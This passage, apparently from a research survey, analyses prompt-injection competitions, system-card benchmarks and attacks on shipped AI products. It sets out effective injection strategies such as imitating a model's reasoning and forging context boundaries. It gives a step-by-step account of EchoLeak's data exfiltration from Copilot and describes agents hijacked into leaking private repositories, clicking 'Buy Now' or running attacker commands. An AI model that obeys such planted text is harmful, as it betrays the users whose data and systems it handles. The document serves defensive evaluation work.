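The organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts of coding agents and suggest that the scenarios may resemble what models see in safety training. If so, the low rate for coding reflects familiar-looking tests as well as safer agents. The averages also combine models with very different rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were both weaker in computer use than in tool use, but Gemini's rates were 16.2% and 8.9%, while Opus's were 1.1% and 0.6%. Three models couldn't process images and were left out of the computer-use scenarios, so the averages for each setting don't cover the same set of models.

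The confidence intervals are narrow because there were many attempts. But many of those attempts were variations on the same text by the same person, and only eight scenarios involved computer use. A new set of scenarios could easily produce rates outside these intervals.

### Why the organisers call the rates an upper bound

According to the organisers, the rates are an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation, including the user's request and the agent's response, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger attacking by email usually knows none of this. The organisers had also asked vendors to turn off any filters around their models.

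This reasoning covers only what the attacker knows, and the rates could be too low for other reasons. Concealment lowers them, as the figures for harmful actions show. The competition also left out multi-step attacks, such as one planted text that leads the agent to another. The rates are an upper bound only if the attackers were about as good as attackers can be.

OpenAI has since trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested it on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, none of which it had seen in training. Human red-teamers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. GPT-Red had the advantage of training against defender models with a very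 large amount of compute, but a determined attacker could also put in more effort than a hobbyist competing for a share of $40,000.

In a smaller public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant, built on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to get it to reveal a secret. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people tried and that none of roughly 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate for this target would probably be below 0.05%.

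That is a tenth of the Arena's rate for the older Opus 4.5, but it comes from testing one assistant with one secret and one attack route, and the assistant's instructions specifically warned it not to reveal credentials in response to an email. Opus 4.5 had also resisted every attack in 24 of 37 Arena scenarios, and a challenge based on any one of those would have produced the same perfect score. Willison saw the result as evidence that training has made injection much harder, but still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

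### Attacks that move from one model to another

An attacker often doesn't know which model an agent uses, so it matters whether text that works on one model also works on others. The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena selected 2,679 winning attacks, at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, and reran them on all 13 models and two more. They arranged the results in a matrix, where each row contains the attacks that originally broke one model and each column shows how often those attacks worked on one target model.

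| Attacks that had originally broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that succeeded against resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. The organisers argue that safety training removes the simple weaknesses that are enough to break a weak model, so an attack that still works must exploit something more basic in how models follow instructions.

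The scenarios may also have contributed to this asymmetry. The set contained only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, which must have come from scenarios where that model failed. If those scenarios were easier to attack, attacks from them would do well on every model, regardless of their wording. Comparing attacks on different models within the same scenario would test this.

The overall transfer rates need a similar correction because they include reruns of attacks on the model they originally broke. Opus 4.5's rate of 2.5% is about 67 successes out of 2,679. At least half of the 44 attacks that had already broken Opus 4.5 worked again, so they account for about a third or more of those 67 successes.

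The 2025 competition showed the same pattern. Attacks that succeeded against more resistant models transferred better, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about that competition, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks work across models. Human-written attacks therefore transfer more widely than the gibberish strings in the earlier AgentDojo experiment, which almost never worked outside the family of models they came from.

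The asymmetry affects what researchers can safely publish. Gray Swan released 95 attacks that broke the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B but failed on every closed model. It shared the full set of attacks with UK AISI and CAISI, and gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models.

### Attack families that work in many scenarios

The Arena's organisers used language models to sort the attacks into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, which worked in 4.3% of attempts, imitated the target model's own reasoning so that the model would seem to have already decided to act. Other strategies did almost as well, including false boundaries between parts of the context, promises and threats, and instructions to stop checking for danger. Emotional appeals worked in 1.6% of attempts.

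These rates are not a reliable ranking of the strategies, because a typical attempt combined about four of them and a few persistent participants could account for much of one strategy's total. The success of false boundaries is still consistent with how models process their context, since the real boundaries are also only tokens.

The organisers also looked for single texts that worked across many scenarios and models with small changes. One participant wrote the largest group, 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the whole conversation as a simulation that the attacker controlled. A person who finds such a template can break another agent with much less work than the first one took.

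The AgentBeats Security Arena, which the cloud company Lambda ran with the University of California, Berkeley, examined the same question with programs as competitors. According to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, 22 teams each built one attacking agent and one defending agent. All of them used the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, so a team could win only through better design. The attacker saw the full history of a battle and adapted each round, while the defender kept no memory between rounds. An attack won if it changed a particular field in the defender's output, such as the quantity in an order.

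The teams first competed on ten public scenarios, and the organisers then ran their agents on 21 hidden ones. One team ranked at least 13 places lower on the hidden scenarios. Its attacker recognised the type of scenario and chose a specialised attack for it, and this preparation did not carry over to the hidden set. Another team, which used a general set of techniques, rose at least 13 places.

The hidden scenarios produced 1,433 winning attacks, which Lambda sorted into ten clusters by the kind of argument used. Four clusters contained 664 of the attacks (46%) and together covered 14 of the 21 scenarios. In one of these clusters, attackers falsely claimed that the request had already been approved, which worked on an agent that reviewed expenses and one that reordered industrial supplies. Each of the other six clusters came mostly from a single scenario.

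A company that thoroughly tests its expense agent may therefore also learn something about its supply agent, provided it records which kinds of argument worked. It would still need separate tests for attacks that depend on one setting. Lambda found that attacks on a single email-sorting agent fell into three clusters, so a thousand attempts in one style would have missed the other two.

About 9% of the winning attacks were nearly identical to one that failed, sometimes differing by only one word. Lambda treats these pairs as near misses that show how fragile a defence can be. Chance could explain some of them, since models can respond differently to the same text, and many winning attacks in Gray Swan's Arena failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. Running both attacks in each pair many times would show whether the difference in wording mattered.

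### Whether more capable models resist better

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena found only a weak link between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. The organisers measured capability with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across the 13 models, higher scores tended to go with lower attack success rates (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), and a linear fit accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in attack success. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about 30% of the time.

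With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could not have detected a moderate relationship. The result is compatible with either no link or a fairly useful one.

Individual comparisons show more clearly that capability alone doesn't make a model resistant to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the attack success rate did fall as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The organisers conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes from these differences that comparative tests can help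 people choose a model for an agent.

### Who attacked, and under what conditions

Participants choose to enter, and a few account for most of the activity. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of it. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles one regular, Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who began breaking models for fun. Bettridge entered more than 1,000 challenges on the site in about a year and earned $10,000. Such regulars are probably better at attacking models than most criminals today, but they have little reason to spend weeks on one target when the prizes reward many quick successes.

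Effort was also uneven across models. GPT-5.1 joined the Arena only for the second of its two main waves. In the 2025 competition, OpenAI's o3 was added late, when participants already knew what tended to work, which may have inflated its rate, according to the paper. The Arena's organisers found that the models with the highest rates had not simply attracted more people. The order of the models also stayed largely the same throughout the competition. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

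The organisers switched off extended reasoning by default, although many people use agents with it on. They could test its effect only on Kimi K2, where the selected attacks worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. One model is not enough to establish the effect in general, and in the 2025 results reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly but made almost no difference to o3-mini. It is also unclear whether imitating a model's reasoning would still be the best strategy against a model that reasons first.

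Several organisations helped run tests of their own products. Anthropic proposed the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and commented on its design and the resulting paper. An Anthropic model came first. Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI gave feedback on the paper. According to Forbes, Gray Swan's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

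None of this shows that anyone biased the results, and several features of the competition make that harder. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Gray Swan published the scenarios and the judging system, and the two government institutes have the full data and can run the benchmark themselves. Unequal access to the attacks could still affect later comparisons. Participating developers can train on the attacks they receive, while other companies have only the small public sample. Gray Swan withholds some attacks, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because the withheld attacks came from the same people in the same weeks as the shared ones.

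### Later rounds

Gray Swan has turned the Arena into a recurring event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Scores from different rounds are hard to compare. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, whereas the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 is per attempt.

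In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The Beam report describes a three-week contest called IPI Black, in which participants attack production agent frameworks with indirect injection. Reflection is one of the sponsors, and its own model is among the targets. Attacking a production framework tests both the model and the permissions and checks around it. The earlier competitions, which used simulated tools and disabled filters, mostly left out those permissions and checks.

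On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) announced a public tracker of model safety that includes a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The company now reports more than 23,000 red-teamers in the Arena and uses their attacks to develop its benchmarks. It says it pays for these public evaluations itself, keeps control of the findings and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest.

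## Tests of released models by developers and independent evaluators

The most recent prompt-injection scores for released models come from Gray Swan's new Frontier Hazard Tracker. It covers 17 benchmarks, and the one for prompt injection measures how often an attacker compromises an agent within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, reports that two Google models lead, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives a figure for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

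| Model | Developer | Compromised within 15 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

Attacks on Nemotron reached a 94.3% success rate within 15 independent attempts, which implies that each attempt succeeds at least 17% of the time on average. An attacker who plants text on a few web pages could expect to hijack such an agent quickly.

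Models whose weights anyone can download generally did worse than closed ones. Safety training may explain most of the gap, but filters may also have protected some closed models in Gray Swan's earlier tests, because the testers reached those models through the developers' public services. A downloaded model has no filter unless someone installs one. Nemotron's low score is still the relevant one for a company that plans to run the model on its own machines. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan told reporters that such a company needs to know the model has reasonable alignment by default.

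These attack success rates are much lower than the previous year's, but the tests differed too much to show how much of the drop reflects real improvement. In November 2025, The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 in a Gray Swan test, which allowed up to 100 attempts and used different attacks.

### One benchmark, two editions

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, long documents that accompany new models. Two of Anthropic's 2026 cards, published a few months apart, report results on the same benchmark, so readers can see how much a score can change when the model stays the same.

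The benchmark comes from Gray Swan's indirect injection competitions. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains that this benchmark replaced the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, on which Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases. Each scenario tests whether an attack can make the agent take a harmful action that the user can't reverse, such as leaking private data or sending money. Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks and kept those that worked on many models. The attacks are fixed texts, so "15 attempts" here means 15 stored attacks, none revised for the model being tested.

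| Model | Opus 5 card: 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Fable 5.1 card: 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not yet released | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Best model from another company | 16.5% (Muse Spark) | 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

All the rates are for 15 attempts. The 2.8% for Fable 5 comes from a chart in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

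Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the cards, but the testing had changed too, so the increase doesn't show that the model got worse. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks. Anthropic had also begun requiring outside testers to leave on its blocking classifiers, programs that look for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests and can pass them to an older Claude model. Because the two changes came together, the cards don't show how much each contributed.

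The choice of models changed too. The Fable 5.1 card leaves out models that recent competitions had targeted, because a model usually does worse on attacks that people wrote while trying to break it. In the earlier card, Anthropic kept Gemini 3.1 Pro in the chart but warned that its results weren't directly comparable.

Fable 5.1's 1.0% and Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% may not be comparable, even though both come from Gray Swan tests that allow 15 attacks. Gray Swan updates its attacks as new competitions end, and the 1.3-point difference is smaller than the change in Opus 5's score from one edition to the next.

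Comparisons within one edition are much more reliable. In the Opus 5 card, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than for 15 attempts against Opus 5. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 20.0% against Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% against Terra and Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others may have had some, so any bias from safeguards favored the other models.

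Even a sound average can mislead someone who uses only one kind of agent. Fable 5.1's average of 1.0% combines 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding agents and 0.0% for agents that call ordinary tools.

### Coding agents and the fallback model

Anthropic tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan sells. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer ones in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. For the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan also built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

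The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning switched on. Probes are safeguards that inspect each tool result for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Older attacker, Opus 5 card | Older attacker, Fable 5.1 card | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
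| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Fable 5 | Not listed | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | Not listed | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The older attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose almost fivefold between the cards, while its rate against Sonnet 5 stayed the same. The blocking classifiers explain the difference. In the second test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 and none of those meant for Sonnet 5. If 7% of attacks succeed against Opus 4.8, those requests alone would produce an overall rate of about 4%, more than enough to account for the increase.

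Fable 5.1 was affected even more. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks on those succeeded 9.77% of the time. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% in the table therefore almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8.

A programmer who uses Fable 5.1 gets a response from whichever model handles the request, so 9.26% is the right figure for the product in that test, but it reveals very little about the new model. The perfect record on 369 requests also reveals very little, because the classifier had already removed everything that looked like a cybersecurity problem and the remaining requests may have contained milder attacks.

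A safeguard against one danger had thus made the agent easier to hijack by handing its work to a less resistant model. On the benchmark from the public competitions, however, the two models had nearly the same attack success rate, with one success in 1,653 runs on the fallback model and four in 5,471 runs on Fable 5.1. Anthropic writes that it is working on how its classifiers interact. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 still hands blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but such blocks are about 60% less frequent than with Fable 5.1. Fewer coding sessions should therefore end up with the older model.

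The stronger attacker changed the results far more than the fallback did. Its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the older attacker in the same scenarios. Anthropic confirms that some of these attacks broke Opus 5 itself. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the older attacker but much better against the stronger one.

For Fable 5.1, all the successful attacks were again on requests handled by Opus 4.8, which made up about 64% of the total. The overall attack success rate was 56.87%, which implies that Opus 4.8 followed the planted instructions in nearly nine out of ten of those requests.

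Probes reduced Opus 5's rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios at least once in 200 attempts. The probes helped Sonnet 5 much less, perhaps because they miss the same attacks that get past the model.

Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a useful stress test but considers its conditions much more generous than a real attacker's. The stronger attacker practises on the same scenarios it is tested on, whereas a criminal doesn't know the victim's project and might attract attention by making 200 attempts. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast. But anyone can subscribe to a popular coding agent and practise on their own project, so the older attacker's 2.68% isn't a safe forecast either. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding benchmark.

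### Computer use and a mislabelled setting

Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer has only 14 scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. In the first card, Opus 5 failed in 0.54% of attempts with extended reasoning and 0.39% without it. Opus 4.8 failed in 7.14% with it and 6.21% without it. Extended reasoning seemed to make little difference.

Gray Swan then found that a change in the default settings had left reasoning on in the runs labelled "without thinking" for the newest models, including Opus 5. The Fable 5.1 card gives the corrected results, 0.18% with reasoning and 3.57% without. The corrected runs also used the fallback, so the two cards still don't match exactly.

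Reasoning doesn't always help, though. It cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47%, but slightly raised it against Opus 5, from 84.94% to 90.93%. A score published without the reasoning setting could therefore be too high or too low.

With so few scenarios, whether Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 looks better can also depend on whether one counts failed attempts or scenarios with a failure. Fable 5.1 failed twice in 2,800 attempts, in two different scenarios, and one of those failures came from the fallback model. Opus 5 failed five times, always in the same scenario. Anthropic rightly treats the two models as equal.

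### What other developers and evaluators publish

The coding, computer-use and browser tables in Anthropic's cards include only Claude models, so buyers can't use them to compare the safety of Claude and GPT as browser agents. The other companies' documents don't offer a shared test for this comparison either.

VentureBeat compared what four companies had published by the spring of 2026. In its 244-page system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic used the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, Shade and an internal browser test with 129 environments. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI used an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google divided its safety information on Gemini 3 between a model card and a report on its Frontier Safety Framework. Meta had no comparable card for its Llama models, which it releases with open weights and a set of safety tools called Purple Llama.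 VentureBeat concluded that quick comparisons are unreliable wherever the companies' practices differ.

| Kind of agent | Anthropic's tests | Whether the cards include rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed (tools, coding and screen) | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | Yes |
| Coding | Shade, 40 scenarios | No |
| Computer use | Shade, 14 scenarios | No |
| Browser | Internal test, 110 or 129 scenarios | No |

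A model's result on one surface can't substitute for missing results on others. Attacks succeeded less often against Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, than against Sonnet 5 on the mixed benchmark (2.6% versus 5.9% within 15 attempts) and in computer use (0.82% versus 2.25% of attempts). In the browser test without safeguards, however, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

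The ranking of models can also change with the form of the attack. The networking company Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker adapts over several turns. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1, but fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models. These were attacks on chatbots rather than planted text, but the results are still a reason not to rely on one attack format.

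Government testers can run the same test on rival companies' models. In September 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In the simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. The underlying rates matter too, because 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% are the same ratio but would call for different precautions. All the models tested are now more than a year old.

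*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) examines where attacks stop, which a single success rate does not show. It followed a secret marker through 950 runs of agents built on five models, across six kinds of entry point. The test records whether the marker reached an agent, whether the agent stored it and passed it on, and whether the final harmful action happened. Every model was exposed in every run, so all the differences arose after the agent had read the text. Wang concludes that safety in multi-agent systems depends on the stage of the process rather than on the model's capability. As in WASP, an evaluator who counts an earlier stage will publish a higher rate.

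### Who pays for the tests

Much of the public evidence depends on Gray Swan, which runs the competitions, maintains the benchmark that Anthropic reports, supplies Shade and publishes the tracker. It also sells Cygnal, a filter that blocks attacks on agents in use. Link (2026) reports in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that the company raised $40 million from investors in May 2026.

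The company that ran the tests counts the developers it tests among its customers, so it has a reason not to embarrass them. It also sells attack tools and filters, so it benefits when unprotected models look weak. Neither motive obviously favours one developer over another, so the ranking may be less prone to bias than the absolute rates.

The developers that helped with the competition behind the benchmark also helped to write the paper about it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which has 17 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and five from CAISI and UK AISI. Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but its own model still came last on injection.

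Anthropic decides which tests go into its cards and when to retire one. This gives it an advantage, but it has also published unflattering results, including the 90.93% for Opus 5 and the corrected reasoning scores. Without the extra detail on the fallback model, outsiders could not have explained why a new model seemed to do worse than an old one. Companies that publish one internal score are a larger problem, because readers can't check what it leaves out.

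### Whether browser injection is nearly solved

When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, The Decoder's headline suggested that it might have solved prompt injection in browsers. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that the model "is very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The main evidence is Anthropic's browser test, which uses attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 environments, with ten attempts at each. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works on a user's behalf, and a program checked whether each attack had succeeded. The results below are for agents with reasoning turned on.

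| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken in auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The models themselves had clearly improved, since Opus 5's rate was less than an eighth of Opus 4.8's under the same conditions. But the rate of zero was recorded with auto mode on, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Even Opus 4.8, which failed in most scenarios without safeguards, failed in only one with auto mode on. As The Decoder also points out, reaching zero takes both the model and the protective software.

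Many people will use neither of the tested configurations. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off, but Anthropic did not test the probes without auto mode. Outside developers who build their own browser agents on Opus 5 may have none of these safeguards, in which case 3.70% is the closer figure for their agents.

The attacks may also have been weaker than they look. Anthropic called the test adaptive in the Opus 5 card, but explained in the later card that the attacks in a 110-environment version were first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied to newer models. Attackers who worked directly on Opus 5, with auto mode on, might have found something these attacks missed. Earlier cards included a live bug bounty in which people attacked the latest model, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being prepared when its card came out.

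In the 110-environment version, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5.1 in auto mode. One succeeded against Fable 5, after the session had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and 21 of those involved a fallback model. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found all were in low-severity scenarios.

With zero failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real web pages may differ from the test environments in ways that affect the results, and newer models may detect the difference. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 produced text suggesting they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

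Auto mode could also be blocking actions that users want. The browser table gives no completion rate for ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how much the protection interferes with them.

Anthropic has good evidence that its safeguards stop a large collection of known browser attacks. To show that the problem is nearly solved, it would need a similar result against attackers who had trained on the complete product. Anthropic has published results for a much stronger attacker only in coding, where the failure rate of Opus 5 with probes rose from 0.39% of attempts to 18.21%. A browser agent might resist such an attacker better, because auto mode adds a second layer that those coding runs didn't have, but the published browser tests don't show whether it would.

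## Demonstrated attacks on shipped products through planted content

Benchmarks and competitions mostly use simulated mailboxes and websites, but security researchers also attack products that people already use. They plant text in an email, a web page or a code project, let the product read it on a test account, and record what happens.

One successful attack shows that planted text can cause harm through a real product, but not how reliable the attack is or how often anyone uses it. Most write-ups describe a single successful run, and researchers seldom publish their failures, so readers can't tell whether a team that reports two working attacks tried two ideas or forty. Many of the researchers also work for companies that sell protection against these attacks.

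| Product | What the researchers planted | Permission that made it harmful | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | Reading the user's mail, files and chats | May 2025 |
| Claude Desktop with GitHub's tools | A public bug report | Reading private projects and publishing in public ones | GitHub can't repair it alone |
| Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | A product review | Clicking anything on the page | None known to the researchers in July 2026 |
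| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | A comment or a proposed code change | Running commands and accepting changes | None known to the researchers in July 2026 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | A project's introductory file | Running commands without asking | None reported |
| ChatGPT | A shared file, then an email | Saving memories, reading mail and opening web addresses | December 2025 |
| Codex and Claude Code | An instruction file in the Downloads folder | Running commands and installing software | The researchers see no bug to patch |

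### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak a company's internal data. The flaw is called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of how it worked.

1. The attacker's email arrives in an employee's mailbox. Microsoft's injection filter lets it through because it reads like a request to a human colleague and never mentions AI.
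2. The employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant passages, and adds the attacker's email to the context along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the email's instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and include it in the web address of an image. A filter should have removed outside addresses from the answer, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
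4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts only approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, fetches outside addresses on request and so passes the data to the attacker.

Copilot had no tool for sending email, so the attack sent data out by having Copilot display an image. To make Copilot more likely to retrieve the planted email, the team made it long, with sections on many ordinary office topics, such as leave and staff induction. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

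Researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. An earlier attack on the same product required a click. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox and display a link with the stolen data hidden in it. Microsoft learned of that flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the newer flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

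Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. A lack of complaints from customers would be weak evidence that no attacks occurred, because the email also told Copilot not to mention it and a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

### A public bug report that exposed private code

Programmers keep projects in repositories on GitHub, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed how an issue could expose a user's private repositories. Willison used this case to illustrate the lethal trifecta.

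The team set up a demonstration account with a public Pacman game and several private repositories, and connected it to Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus. They planted instructions in an issue on the game, then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public project. Anyone could then read the user's private project names, salary and plan to move to South America.

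Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so a careful user could have stopped this attack. Invariant Labs argue that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but they give no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this claim as the researchers' suspicion.

GitHub's server carried out valid requests from an authorised user, so GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server. Invariant Labs recommend limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule their own product can enforce. This would have stopped the leak but would also prevent legitimate work that spans two repositories.

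### Forged facts instead of commands

In both of these cases the attacker planted an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no instruction, in which the attacker forges a fact that the agent relies on as it continues the user's task.

In the earlier email example, the flyer's sender could replace the sentence addressed to AI assistants with text formatted like another inbox message from the building manager, saying that the water will stay on after all. If the model reads this text as a separate message, the user gets a false summary that attributes the claim to the manager.

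Choi and colleagues divide the context into instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. Trusted data comes from the tools themselves, such as the sender's name, a button's identifier or the record of earlier tool calls. Untrusted data is whatever an outsider can write, such as the body of an email. The attacker adds text A to the untrusted data, and the two kinds of attack differ in where the model in effect places it:

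Instruction injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

Frameworks separate these fields with punctuation and labels. An ordinary program reads these marks by strict rules, so an imitation has to be exact to work, but a language model only estimates where one field ends and the next begins. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 inexact punctuation that a strict program would treat as plain text, forgeries in structured records still worked 36% to 43% of the time.

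A web agent's software lists the buttons and text on a page and gives each item a number. The model chooses a number, and the software clicks the matching item. On a test shop, the team posted a product review containing a fake entry for a "Read More" button, with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When asked to summarise the reviews, the agent tried to click "Read More" and clicked "Buy Now" instead.

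The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, which all number items in a predictable order. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each item a random identifier that an attacker can't easily guess. This suggests a simple fix for the other products, which is to randomize their identifiers too.

In one attack, the user asks a coding agent to apply a fix that a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project, suggested in the comments on an issue. The attacker posts a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment from a maintainer, recommending a software package. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted the forged name and moved to run the attacker's command on the user's computer. The forged name made the difference, because the agents generally refused such suggestions when they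 came openly from an unknown user.

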